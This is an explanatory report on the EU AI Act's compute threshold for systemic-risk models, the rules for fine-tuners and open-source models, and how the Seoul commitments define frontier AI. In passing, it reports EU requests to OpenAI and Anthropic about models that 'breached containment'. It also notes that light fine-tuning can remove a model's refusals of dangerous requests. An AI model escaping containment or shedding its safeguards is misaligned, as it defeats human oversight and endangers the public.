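The Act does not specify when a firm that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model. According to the European Commission, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

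The rule applies only to organisations other than the original developer. If the developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's API, it can be less clear who is modifying it. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

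For an original model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a modifier becomes a provider only if its further training takes more than a third of that, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The modification alone would then exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the Act presumes that a whole model has high-impact capabilities.

The short compute formula shows what this means in practice. If the modifier trains all of the model's parameters, N is the same for the original training and for the modification, so it cancels out:

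(6 × N × D_new) / (6 × N × D_original) = D_new / D_original

The modifier therefore needs more than a third as many training tokens as the original developer used. If the model has 400 billion parameters, the original developer trained it on about 16 trillion tokens, and the modifier would need a little over 5 trillion. A hospital group that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of medical records would use 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one five-thousandth of the compute threshold.

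The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed amount because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed amount would have treated modifiers of large models more strictly for the same work.

If a modifier can't be expected to know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

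Both substitutes are usually much stricter than the normal rule. For the model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold falls to about a quarter of its normal level. The difference can be far greater for models below the systemic-risk class. Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters using 5 × 10^24 FLOP but published only the weights. A modifier that knew the compute figure could train the model on up to about 4 trillion tokens before becoming a provider. A modifier that didn't know it, and couldn't estimate it because the amount of training data was also unknown, would become a provider after about 80 billion tokens. Training on 80 billion tokens is still a large project, but a well-funded company could do it to adapt a model to a new language.

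Few modifiers are likely to qualify as providers, however. The European Commission expects this only "in exceptional circumstances". In its guidelines, it calls the criterion primarily forward-looking, since firms may use more compute on modifications in future. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed when it consulted on the draft that no existing modification would make a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model.

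Modifiers that qualify as providers have lighter duties than the original developer, because their documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. The additional duties for systemic-risk models still apply in full. If the original model was in that class, the European Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

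The rule is weak because compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risk. Very little further training could remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Such a modification could fall under the Commission's general principle, which refers to significant changes in systemic risk, but it would not meet the Commission's numerical criterion.

### Open-source exemptions

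Providers of open-source models don't need to draw up technical documentation for the authorities or information for businesses that build on the model. Providers based outside the EU also don't need an authorised representative if their models are open-source. They all still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

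To qualify, the provider must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission says licences fail if, for example, they allow only research or non-commercial use, or require a separate agreement once a product exceeds a certain number of users. Licensors may still require credit or restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

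The provider must not make money from access to the model either. It does not qualify for the exemption if it charges for commercial use or offers the model only on its own website with paid advertising. It can still sell optional support or premium tools alongside a freely available model.

None of the exemptions applies to systemic-risk models, so a developer that releases one under a completely open licence has the same duties as a developer that keeps its weights secret. The EU created the exemptions because openness supports research and already provides much of the transparency that documentation is meant to achieve, but openness does not by itself make a very capable model less dangerous.

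### Models marketed before August 2025

Providers of models already on the EU market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Even then, the European Commission does not require them to retrain their models, or make them "unlearn" data, if they cannot undo what they did in the past, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and training summary.

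The transition period covers these models throughout their lifecycle. The Commission counts everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run, including later versions, as part of one model's lifecycle. A company that launched a model in June 2025 and released an improved version in 2026 could therefore argue that it has until August 2027 to comply for both, provided it built the new version from the original pre-training run. A version built from a new pre-training run is a new model, and the duties apply from the day it reaches the EU market.

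## Systemic risk and the 10^25 FLOP presumption

The strictest rules in Chapter V apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Article 51 sets out which models belong to this class, and Article 52 sets out the procedure. The legal test is how capable the model is. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model meets this test, which the provider can try to rebut.

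### High-impact capabilities

Under Article 51(1) of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, which is close to how the Seoul signatories defined frontier AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) accurately describes the EU as regulating AI systems according to their risks, but general-purpose models according to their capabilities.

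The standard for high-impact capabilities changes as models improve. The European Commission says in its guidelines that it expects the level of capability required by the definition to change over time. A model that had high-impact capabilities in 2024 might therefore lack them if its developer had first released it in 2026.

Article 51 requires capabilities to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The Commission can specify these in delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the Act empowers it to adopt and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. It had not done so when it issued the guidelines in July 2025, so training compute was the only measure with a numerical threshold.

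### What the presumption does

Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission doesn't have to show that the model is among the most advanced, and a provider that disagrees has to produce the evidence.

There is no opposite presumption below the line. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may or may not have high-impact capabilities, and it belongs to the class if it does. Compute and capability can combine in four ways:

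| Training compute | Model matches the most advanced | Model does not match them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | In the class | In the class unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| 10^25 FLOP or less | In the class, but the provider need not notify the Commission | Outside the class unless the Commission designates it |

The provider of a very capable model trained with little compute has the heavier duties from the moment the model has high-impact capabilities. But according to a footnote in the guidelines, a notification is currently triggered only when a model reaches the compute threshold or a downstream modifier makes a large enough change to a model already in the class. The provider could therefore have the duties without having to tell anyone. It might not even know it has them, because there is no official benchmark to check the model against.

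### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate individual models as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the model's performance on benchmarks, its autonomy and access to tools, its reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end users. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion has to be decisive.

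Under a second presumption in the annex, a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, unless shown otherwise, once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. If a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and 12,000 EU firms had accounts to use it, the Commission could presume that the model's reach is large, but it would still have to weigh the other criteria before designating it. Firms that download open weights and run the model on their own computers may never register, so a count of registered users probably understates the reach of open models.

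The AI Act's wording supports arguments both for and against letting the Commission designate a popular but mediocre model because of its reach alone, and only the Court of Justice could settle the matter. Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and recital 111 treats significant market impact as an alternative to high capabilities. However, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider could therefore argue that a model without such capabilities can't pose a systemic risk, however many customers it has.

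### Notification and rebuttal

Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers reserve computing time long before they use it, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has to notify at that point, possibly months before it has a finished model to evaluate. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it.

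The provider can use the same notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the provider should support with benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It will then consider whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which sounds like a demanding standard. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP presumably has a better chance than one at 10^26.

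A provider can instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risks for other reasons. The Commission has ruled out the most obvious argument, that the provider has added safeguards. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses the risks, and the safeguards help the provider fulfil its duty to reduce them. The guidelines give no example of an argument of this kind that would succeed.

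The heavier duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must let the provider respond to a draft decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the heavier duties end when it informs the provider. But the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can designate the model later.

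It is less clear how an older model leaves the class. The Commission assesses whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The provider of a model designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons. The guidelines set out no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the class because of its compute but has since fallen behind newer models, even though such a model may no longer meet the definition of high-impact capabilities.

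Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would not include models whose providers had rebutted the presumption. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one yet.

### What counts as training compute

For systemic-risk models, the threshold applies to cumulative training compute. Recital 111 explains that this includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment. The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions:

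| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Training a larger model from which the developer distils this one | No |
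| Training a reward model, which scores the main model's output | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching researchers something | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, compared with about six for training on it. But the compute for generation can still be large, because a developer may generate far more tokens than it keeps and may use a much larger model than the one it is training.

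The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, although it is now an important part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model (a reward model) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The compute for these adjustments clearly counts, because the Commission includes any compute that contributes directly to updating the parameters. The compute for generating the attempts should probably count too, since they resemble synthetic data that the developer keeps private, and they contribute to the result. The compute for training the reward model does not count, but the guidelines don't address the compute for running it.

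These details can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, which takes 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. During reinforcement learning, the model produces 5 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on all of them, which takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is then 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Producing the attempts took another 1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer includes this, the total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer has to notify the Commission.

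The permitted 30% margin of error is larger than the difference between these two totals. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Firms near the threshold therefore have some room for judgement, though they must document their assumptions.

### Two models on either side of the line

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and is a dense model. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula gives:

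C = 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold. Epoch AI arrives at the same figure and rates its estimate as high-precision. The model would still be well above the threshold if the estimate were 30% too high.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

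C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The calculated pre-training compute for DeepSeek's V3 is about a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model above the threshold. The calculation covers only pre-training, and DeepSeek later used V3 as the basis for its reasoning model R1. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, R1 would be a later stage of the same model, so its additional training would count too. But that training would have had to use about twice as much compute as V3's pre-training for the total to reach 10^25 FLOP.

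Both models are now mainly historical examples, since they came out before August 2025 and developers have since released much stronger ones. They make a good pair because DeepSeek claimed that V3 outperformed other open models and roughly matched the leading closed ones, despite using less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. If the claim was right, V3 might have met the legal capability test at release while being far below the compute threshold.

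### How many models exceed the threshold

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The count dates from about mid-2025, judging by its newest models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Veo 3. Epoch reviewed recent releases from the largest developers, top benchmark scores, and popular downloads on Hugging Face, then estimated each model's compute from the available information. Like the Commission, it did not count later versions built on the same training run as separate models.

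Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For some models, the developer published the number of parameters and training tokens, but for others Epoch had to infer compute from benchmark scores, or from the developer's resources and how good the output looked. Epoch found another 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

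Epoch's count does not show how many models have duties under the AI Act, because it includes models regardless of where their developers were based or whether anyone had placed them on the EU market. One of them, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training. As of December 2026, the worldwide total is almost certainly higher. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, and Epoch projects that a fixed threshold will catch more models every year.

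### Is compute a good proxy?

The argument for using compute has three premises: a provider can measure compute before releasing a model, compute correlates with capability, and capability correlates with risk. If all three are true, a single number lets regulators identify the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone uses them.

**Providers can measure compute before release.** This is the strongest premise, since developers plan their compute budgets in advance. More efficient training methods don't make the operations harder to count. Distillation complicates the count slightly, because the developer has to include the compute for generating private training data but not the compute for training the larger model.

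Cumulative training compute doesn't include compute spent at inference, when a model is answering requests. Nobody can know the total inference compute before release, because it depends on what users ask and how long the model works on each answer. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify, as Epoch's many low-precision and speculative estimates show. The Commission therefore depends on providers to calculate it honestly, although it can request information and impose fines.

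**Compute correlates with capability.** Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a "useful proxy" for capability and cites its link to benchmark performance. To test how close the link is, Epoch took models with known compute, left out one at a time, and estimated the omitted model's compute from its benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

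An error of this size is small compared with the whole range of AI models, some of which take thousands of times more compute than others, but it matters near a legal threshold. The test estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which would put it above the 10^25 threshold, when the real figure was 7.9 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V2 scored like a model with more than four times its actual compute.

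Efficiency gains weaken the correlation between training compute and capability over time. Recital 111 mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to adjust the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold misses models that would once have exceeded it. Better hardware makes each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford to exceed the threshold, including some whose models are no longer near the frontier. Compute is therefore a better guide to capability among models trained at about the same time with similar methods than among models trained years apart.

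Distillation causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B generate a trillion tokens, keeps them private, and trains a model with 10 billion parameters on them. Generating the data takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 6 × 10^22, together less than a tenth of the threshold. The 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP Meta used to train the larger model doesn't count, so the small model would be more capable than its counted compute indicates.

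Inference compute is a further difficulty, because reasoning models can solve harder problems by working on them for longer. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, depending on how much inference compute their users pay for. Epoch did not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, since the usual relationship between scores and training compute might not apply to them.

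Legislators assumed that capability correlates with risk when they defined systemic risk in the Act in terms of high-impact capabilities. This is generally plausible, since a model that can't write working code is unlikely to help anyone break into a computer network. But Epoch's list also includes the video generators Sora and Veo, which may have taken as much compute as leading language models without having the same ability to reason or plan. Their providers might have a reasonable case for rebutting the presumption if the models can't match the most advanced general-purpose models.

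The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon depends on what it can do in absolute terms. As the most advanced models improve, a model can fall below the legal standard without becoming any safer. Efficiency gains and distillation make this more likely to matter, because they allow more developers to produce models with abilities that only the leading models used to have. Using more compute at inference can also make a model more dangerous after its release, without any change to its training.

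Compute is still a sensible way to decide which providers must contact the Commission, because it is easy to check and a provider can contest the result. Article 51 mostly uses it this way. Compute is much less informative about models below the threshold, where the Act relies on the Commission to find the capable ones itself.

### Has the Commission designated any models?

The European Commission says designation is how the Act deals with models that may pose systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. A present-day equivalent of DeepSeek-V3 would be an obvious candidate, since it would be trained with well below 10^25 FLOP but might be close to the frontier.

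The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII by the end of November 2026. One of the two routes to designation begins with an alert from the scientific panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel's experts took up their positions in June 2026, so this route was unavailable for the first ten months in which the rules applied. At the meeting on 23 November, the AI Office briefed the experts on its first enforcement actions. The panel had also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. The Commission's short account of the meeting mentions no designation, but it is not a complete record of the Commission's decisions.

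In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act because it had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). The designation gives OpenAI extra duties concerning illegal content and the protection of minors. It applies to the service and doesn't put any of the models behind ChatGPT in the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

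Designation also takes more work than applying a compute threshold. The Commission has to notice a capable model, gather evidence on several criteria, and defend a decision that the provider can challenge. Meanwhile, the provider has little reason to come forward. The process suits a few exceptional cases better than a market in which many efficient models are close to the frontier.

### The dispute over updating the number

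Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission therefore has a duty to make updates, but a lot of freedom to decide when they are necessary. In an early Q&A, it said it could change the 10^25 FLOP figure, introduce additional thresholds, or do both.

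In a paper of 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to revise the threshold, the reference criteria and the indicators by 2 August 2025, when the duties for model providers would begin to apply (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Bertuzzi and Comte reported no proposed figure. France may well have wanted a higher threshold, since the same paper called for support for European AI start-ups, and Epoch estimates that the French company Mistral AI used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2.

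The deadline passed without a change, and the July 2025 guidelines kept the 10^25 figure. The regulatory news service MLex then reported, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September, apparently of 2025.

In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* summarised an internal Commission note that MLex had seen. In the note, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year but gave lower priority to the systemic-risk criteria, presumably those in Annex XIII. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Both reports can be true, because the Commission could review the threshold without changing it.

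A higher threshold would better reflect the definition of high-impact capabilities. According to Bertuzzi, the current one dates from 2023. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, one of the strongest models of that year, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the threshold. By February 2025, xAI had released Grok-3, which Epoch puts at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. If the presumption covers more models that are far from the frontier, the Commission has to assess more rebuttals, and more of the smaller developers have to prepare them.

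But raising the threshold could remove many models from the presumption at once. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed 10^26 FLOP. Because of efficiency gains, a new model just below 10^26 could be considerably more capable than the models legislators had in mind in 2023. The Commission would then have to designate more of the capable models individually, a power it does not seem to have used yet. Frequent changes to the threshold would also make it harder for developers to plan, which Bertuzzi describes as a tension between adaptability and legal predictability.

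The priorities of February 2026 therefore seem to be in the wrong order. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will rely more on the Annex XIII criteria, so it would help to improve those criteria first. Adding benchmarks under Article 51(3) would also help, because providers of efficient models could then check their models against them.

The first item on the Commission's list for 2026 was an act on procedures for enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes what appears to be this act, which entered into force on 10 August 2026. No similar act on the compute threshold appears to have followed, so at the beginning of December 2026 the threshold still seems to be 10^25 FLOP. The European Parliament and the Council have at least three months to object to a delegated act, so a new threshold adopted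 in December could not take effect before March 2027 unless both waived that period.

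## "Frontier AI" in the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments define frontier AI in a footnote. The wording is close to the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but each company that signed decides for itself which of its models the definition covers.

### The wording of the footnote

According to the text in AGORA, frontier AI in the Seoul commitments means general-purpose "models or systems" that are highly capable. They must be able to carry out "a wide variety of tasks", and their capabilities must "match or exceed" those "present in the most advanced models". Every reference to AI models or systems in the commitments covers only frontier AI.

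"General-purpose" and "a wide variety of tasks" overlap almost completely. Both exclude narrow AI, such as a model that only plays chess. They also exclude narrow models that could be dangerous, such as biological design tools, which scientists use to design proteins and other molecules. G42, a signatory from the United Arab Emirates, goes beyond the Seoul definition by calling it "critical" to develop measures for these tools. The passage is quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

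The phrase "models or systems" was new at Seoul. The UK government's definition of frontier AI for the Bletchley summit, six months earlier, used nearly the same words but mentioned only models. Adding systems widened the definition, because a system can do more than the model inside it. For example, a developer can connect a mid-range model to a search engine and have it check its own answers. If the resulting system matches the capabilities of the best models, it is frontier AI even though the model inside it is not. A signatory that builds a product on another company's leading model also has a frontier AI system, even if it trained no model itself.

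The UK government had also compared models with "today's most advanced models", which a reader could take to mean the models of late 2023. The Seoul signatories dropped "today's", so the comparison is more naturally read as referring to the most advanced models at any given time.

In most cases, whether a model counts as frontier AI depends on whether its capabilities "match or exceed" those of "the most advanced models", and the signatories explained this part of the definition least. They named no benchmark and did not say whether a model has to match the leaders in every capability or only in some, although one model can be excellent at programming and mediocre at biology. They also left unclear whether "the most advanced models" include those that a developer uses internally but has not released. If so, even the best model on the market may not qualify, and nobody outside the leading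 companies can make the comparison.

### A moving class

Because the definition is relative, a model can stop being frontier AI without changing. In 2023, the UK government's examples were the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B among the models at or near the frontier as of August 2024. Developers have since surpassed those models too.

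Read strictly, the definition may cover only one model at a time, or a few that are tied, because a model just behind the leader doesn't match it. Most of the signatories would then have no frontier AI, which can't be what they intended when they promised to publish safety frameworks. The definition therefore needs to include models slightly behind the leader, but the signatories didn't specify how far behind a model can be.

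Suppose three companies release models in the same year, and each model takes the same broad set of tests, scored out of 100. Alder comes out in January with a score of 62, the highest so far. Birch follows in May with 75 and Cedar in September with 72. Whether each model "matches" the most advanced depends on when the comparison takes place and how large a gap it allows:

| Model | Score | At its release, no gap | At its release, within 5 points | In December, no gap | In December, within 5 points | In December, within 15 points |
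|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 62 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Birch | 75 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | 72 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In December, one, two or three models count as frontier models, depending on how large a gap is allowed. Alder qualifies at its release under all three gaps, but by December it qualifies under only one. If a fourth model scores 95 the following January, none of the three earlier models qualifies, even with an allowed gap of 15 points.

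The signatories promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", so a company has to judge whether a model is frontier AI before the model exists. If Cedar's developer began training in March, when Alder was the best model available, it could reasonably have expected to take the lead by ten points. But by the time Cedar was ready, Birch had overtaken it. A cautious developer would treat Cedar as frontier AI from the start, while a less cautious one could wait to see what its competitors released.

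The signatories also did not specify whether the commitments still cover a model after newer models surpass it. They promised to assess risks throughout a model's lifecycle, which suggests that it keeps the status it had at release. Otherwise, a company could stop monitoring a model with millions of users because a rival had launched a better one. However, every paragraph of the commitments is limited to frontier AI, and the text does not fix a model's status at a particular date.

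### The same phrase in the AI Act

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Seoul text uses "present" instead. "Recorded" may refer to documented results, which would make unreleased models less relevant. The Act also applies its test only to models, while the Seoul signatories applied theirs to systems as well. These differences are small, and from the wording alone the two phrases would seem to cover nearly the same AI.

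Each company that signed the Seoul commitments decides for itself which of its models are frontier AI. The EU AI Act, by contrast, backs its test for models with systemic risk with a presumption based on training compute, a duty to notify the European Commission, and a power for the Commission to settle disputed cases. The Seoul commitments invite governments to contribute to thresholds for intolerable risk, but not to decisions about which models are frontier AI. Signatories don't have to publish a list of their frontier models.

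Suppose that Tern Labs, an invented company, signed the Seoul commitments and now sells its model in Paris. A year after the model's release, several competitors have released much stronger ones. Tern can conclude that its model is no longer frontier AI and stop applying the Seoul commitments to it without telling anyone. The presumption under the EU AI Act still applies, because the model's training compute is still 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

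Tern then trains a cheaper model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that is mediocre from the start. Under the AI Act, Tern has to notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties while it tries to rebut the presumption. Under the Seoul commitments, it can decide internally that the model is not frontier AI.

The sets can differ in the other direction too. If Tern used an efficient method to train a model as capable as the best ones with only 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would meet both definitions, but Tern would not have to notify anyone under either instrument. The Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk if it found out how capable the model was. No one has an equivalent power under the Seoul commitments.

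### Are frontier models the same as systemic-risk models?

Barrett and colleagues, most of whom worked at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote their profile to help developers of large general-purpose models manage risks. They say their use of "frontier model" "approximately corresponds" to the AI Act's systemic-risk models and to "dual-use foundation models", the term in a US executive order that the government rescinded in January 2025.

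The profile's definition of frontier models is looser than the one from Seoul. It covers the largest and most capable general-purpose models, typically "above or near to industry-record thresholds" in size, training compute, data or capabilities, and "near" is easier to satisfy than Seoul's "match or exceed". Using the profile to equate the Seoul definition with the AI Act's class therefore combines two approximations.

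The claim was reasonably accurate for new models in August 2024, the date of the profile's examples. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the frontier and well above the Act's compute threshold. The claim is less accurate for models of different ages. Epoch AI estimates that both Mistral Large and Grok-3 are above the threshold, although Grok-3 took about 40 times as much compute. The presumption would apply to both if their developers put them on the EU market, but it would be hard to argue that both were near the industry record in 2025.

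DeepSeek claimed that DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched the leading closed models. If so, it was a frontier model in Berkeley's sense at its release, even though it fell below the Act's threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities.

Barrett and colleagues' guidance covers research models and models that only the developer's own staff will use, but the AI Act excludes models used solely for research and development before they reach the market. A company's model could therefore be a frontier model for months before it counted as a systemic-risk model under the Act, even if the two categories were identical for models on the market.

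The equivalence is fair for the leading companies' best models when they first come out. It is not a reliable guide to a developer's legal duties, and it becomes less accurate as more models pass a fixed threshold and then age.

### Who signed

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that four more had joined by 7 February 2025: Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. No others appear to have joined since. METR counted 20 signatories in December 2025, and in June 2026 the UK government's page still listed 7 February 2025 as its latest update.

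METR also counted which companies had published a safety framework, which the original signatories had promised to do by the AI summit in France in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 had done so by December 2025:

| | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
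| Joined by February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia | MiniMax, 01.AI |

Two of the companies in the right-hand column had published something similar. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, which runs on a phone or other device rather than in a data centre.

DeepSeek is not among the signatories of the Seoul commitments. It joined other Chinese firms in a separate domestic pledge, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found strikingly similar. Both include promises to test for severe threats and to be open about what frontier models can and can't do. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit itself.

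### Signing without a frontier model

A company doesn't need a frontier model to sign the Seoul commitments, because the text doesn't set a test for who can sign. When the UK government announced the original 16 signatories, it emphasised that they came from all over the world rather than that each had a frontier model.

Samsung may be a signatory without a frontier model. Its published framework is about models that run on phones. These have to be small, and a small model seems unlikely to match the most advanced ones running in data centres, though Samsung could have larger models as well. It is also doubtful whether Magic's models meet the definition. In its framework, quoted by METR, Magic promises to develop tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying "frontier coding models". A model that was outstanding at programming and poor at everything else would arguably fail the requirement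 to perform a wide variety of tasks.

A signatory with no frontier AI may have to do almost nothing in practice. The eight numbered commitments, on matters such as risk thresholds and transparency, all concern frontier models or systems. Signatories also promise to publish a framework showing how they have met those commitments, but a company with no frontier AI could say that it has nothing to report.

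The limit to frontier AI applies less clearly to some of the best practices listed in the introduction. For example, the signatories promised to help users understand whether audio or visual content is AI-generated. This promise doesn't mention "models or systems", so the sentence limiting those words to frontier AI doesn't literally apply to it. But the signatories introduced the whole list as practices "related to frontier AI safety", so a company could argue that the promise has the same limit as the rest.

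This makes the eight missing frameworks hard to interpret. A company without a framework may have broken its promise, or it may believe that none of its models is frontier AI, and the commitments do not require it to say which. Mistral AI is an example. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2 was trained with enough compute to meet the EU's presumption of systemic risk, but that does not establish whether the model matched the most advanced ones when Mistral released it.

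### How companies set the scope of their own frameworks

The published frameworks differ a good deal in which models they cover. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) describes frontier AI models in its glossary as having "significant generality" and "high-impact capabilities", both terms from the AI Act. It adds that their general capabilities in reasoning and in acting as agents "near or exceed those of other Google models".

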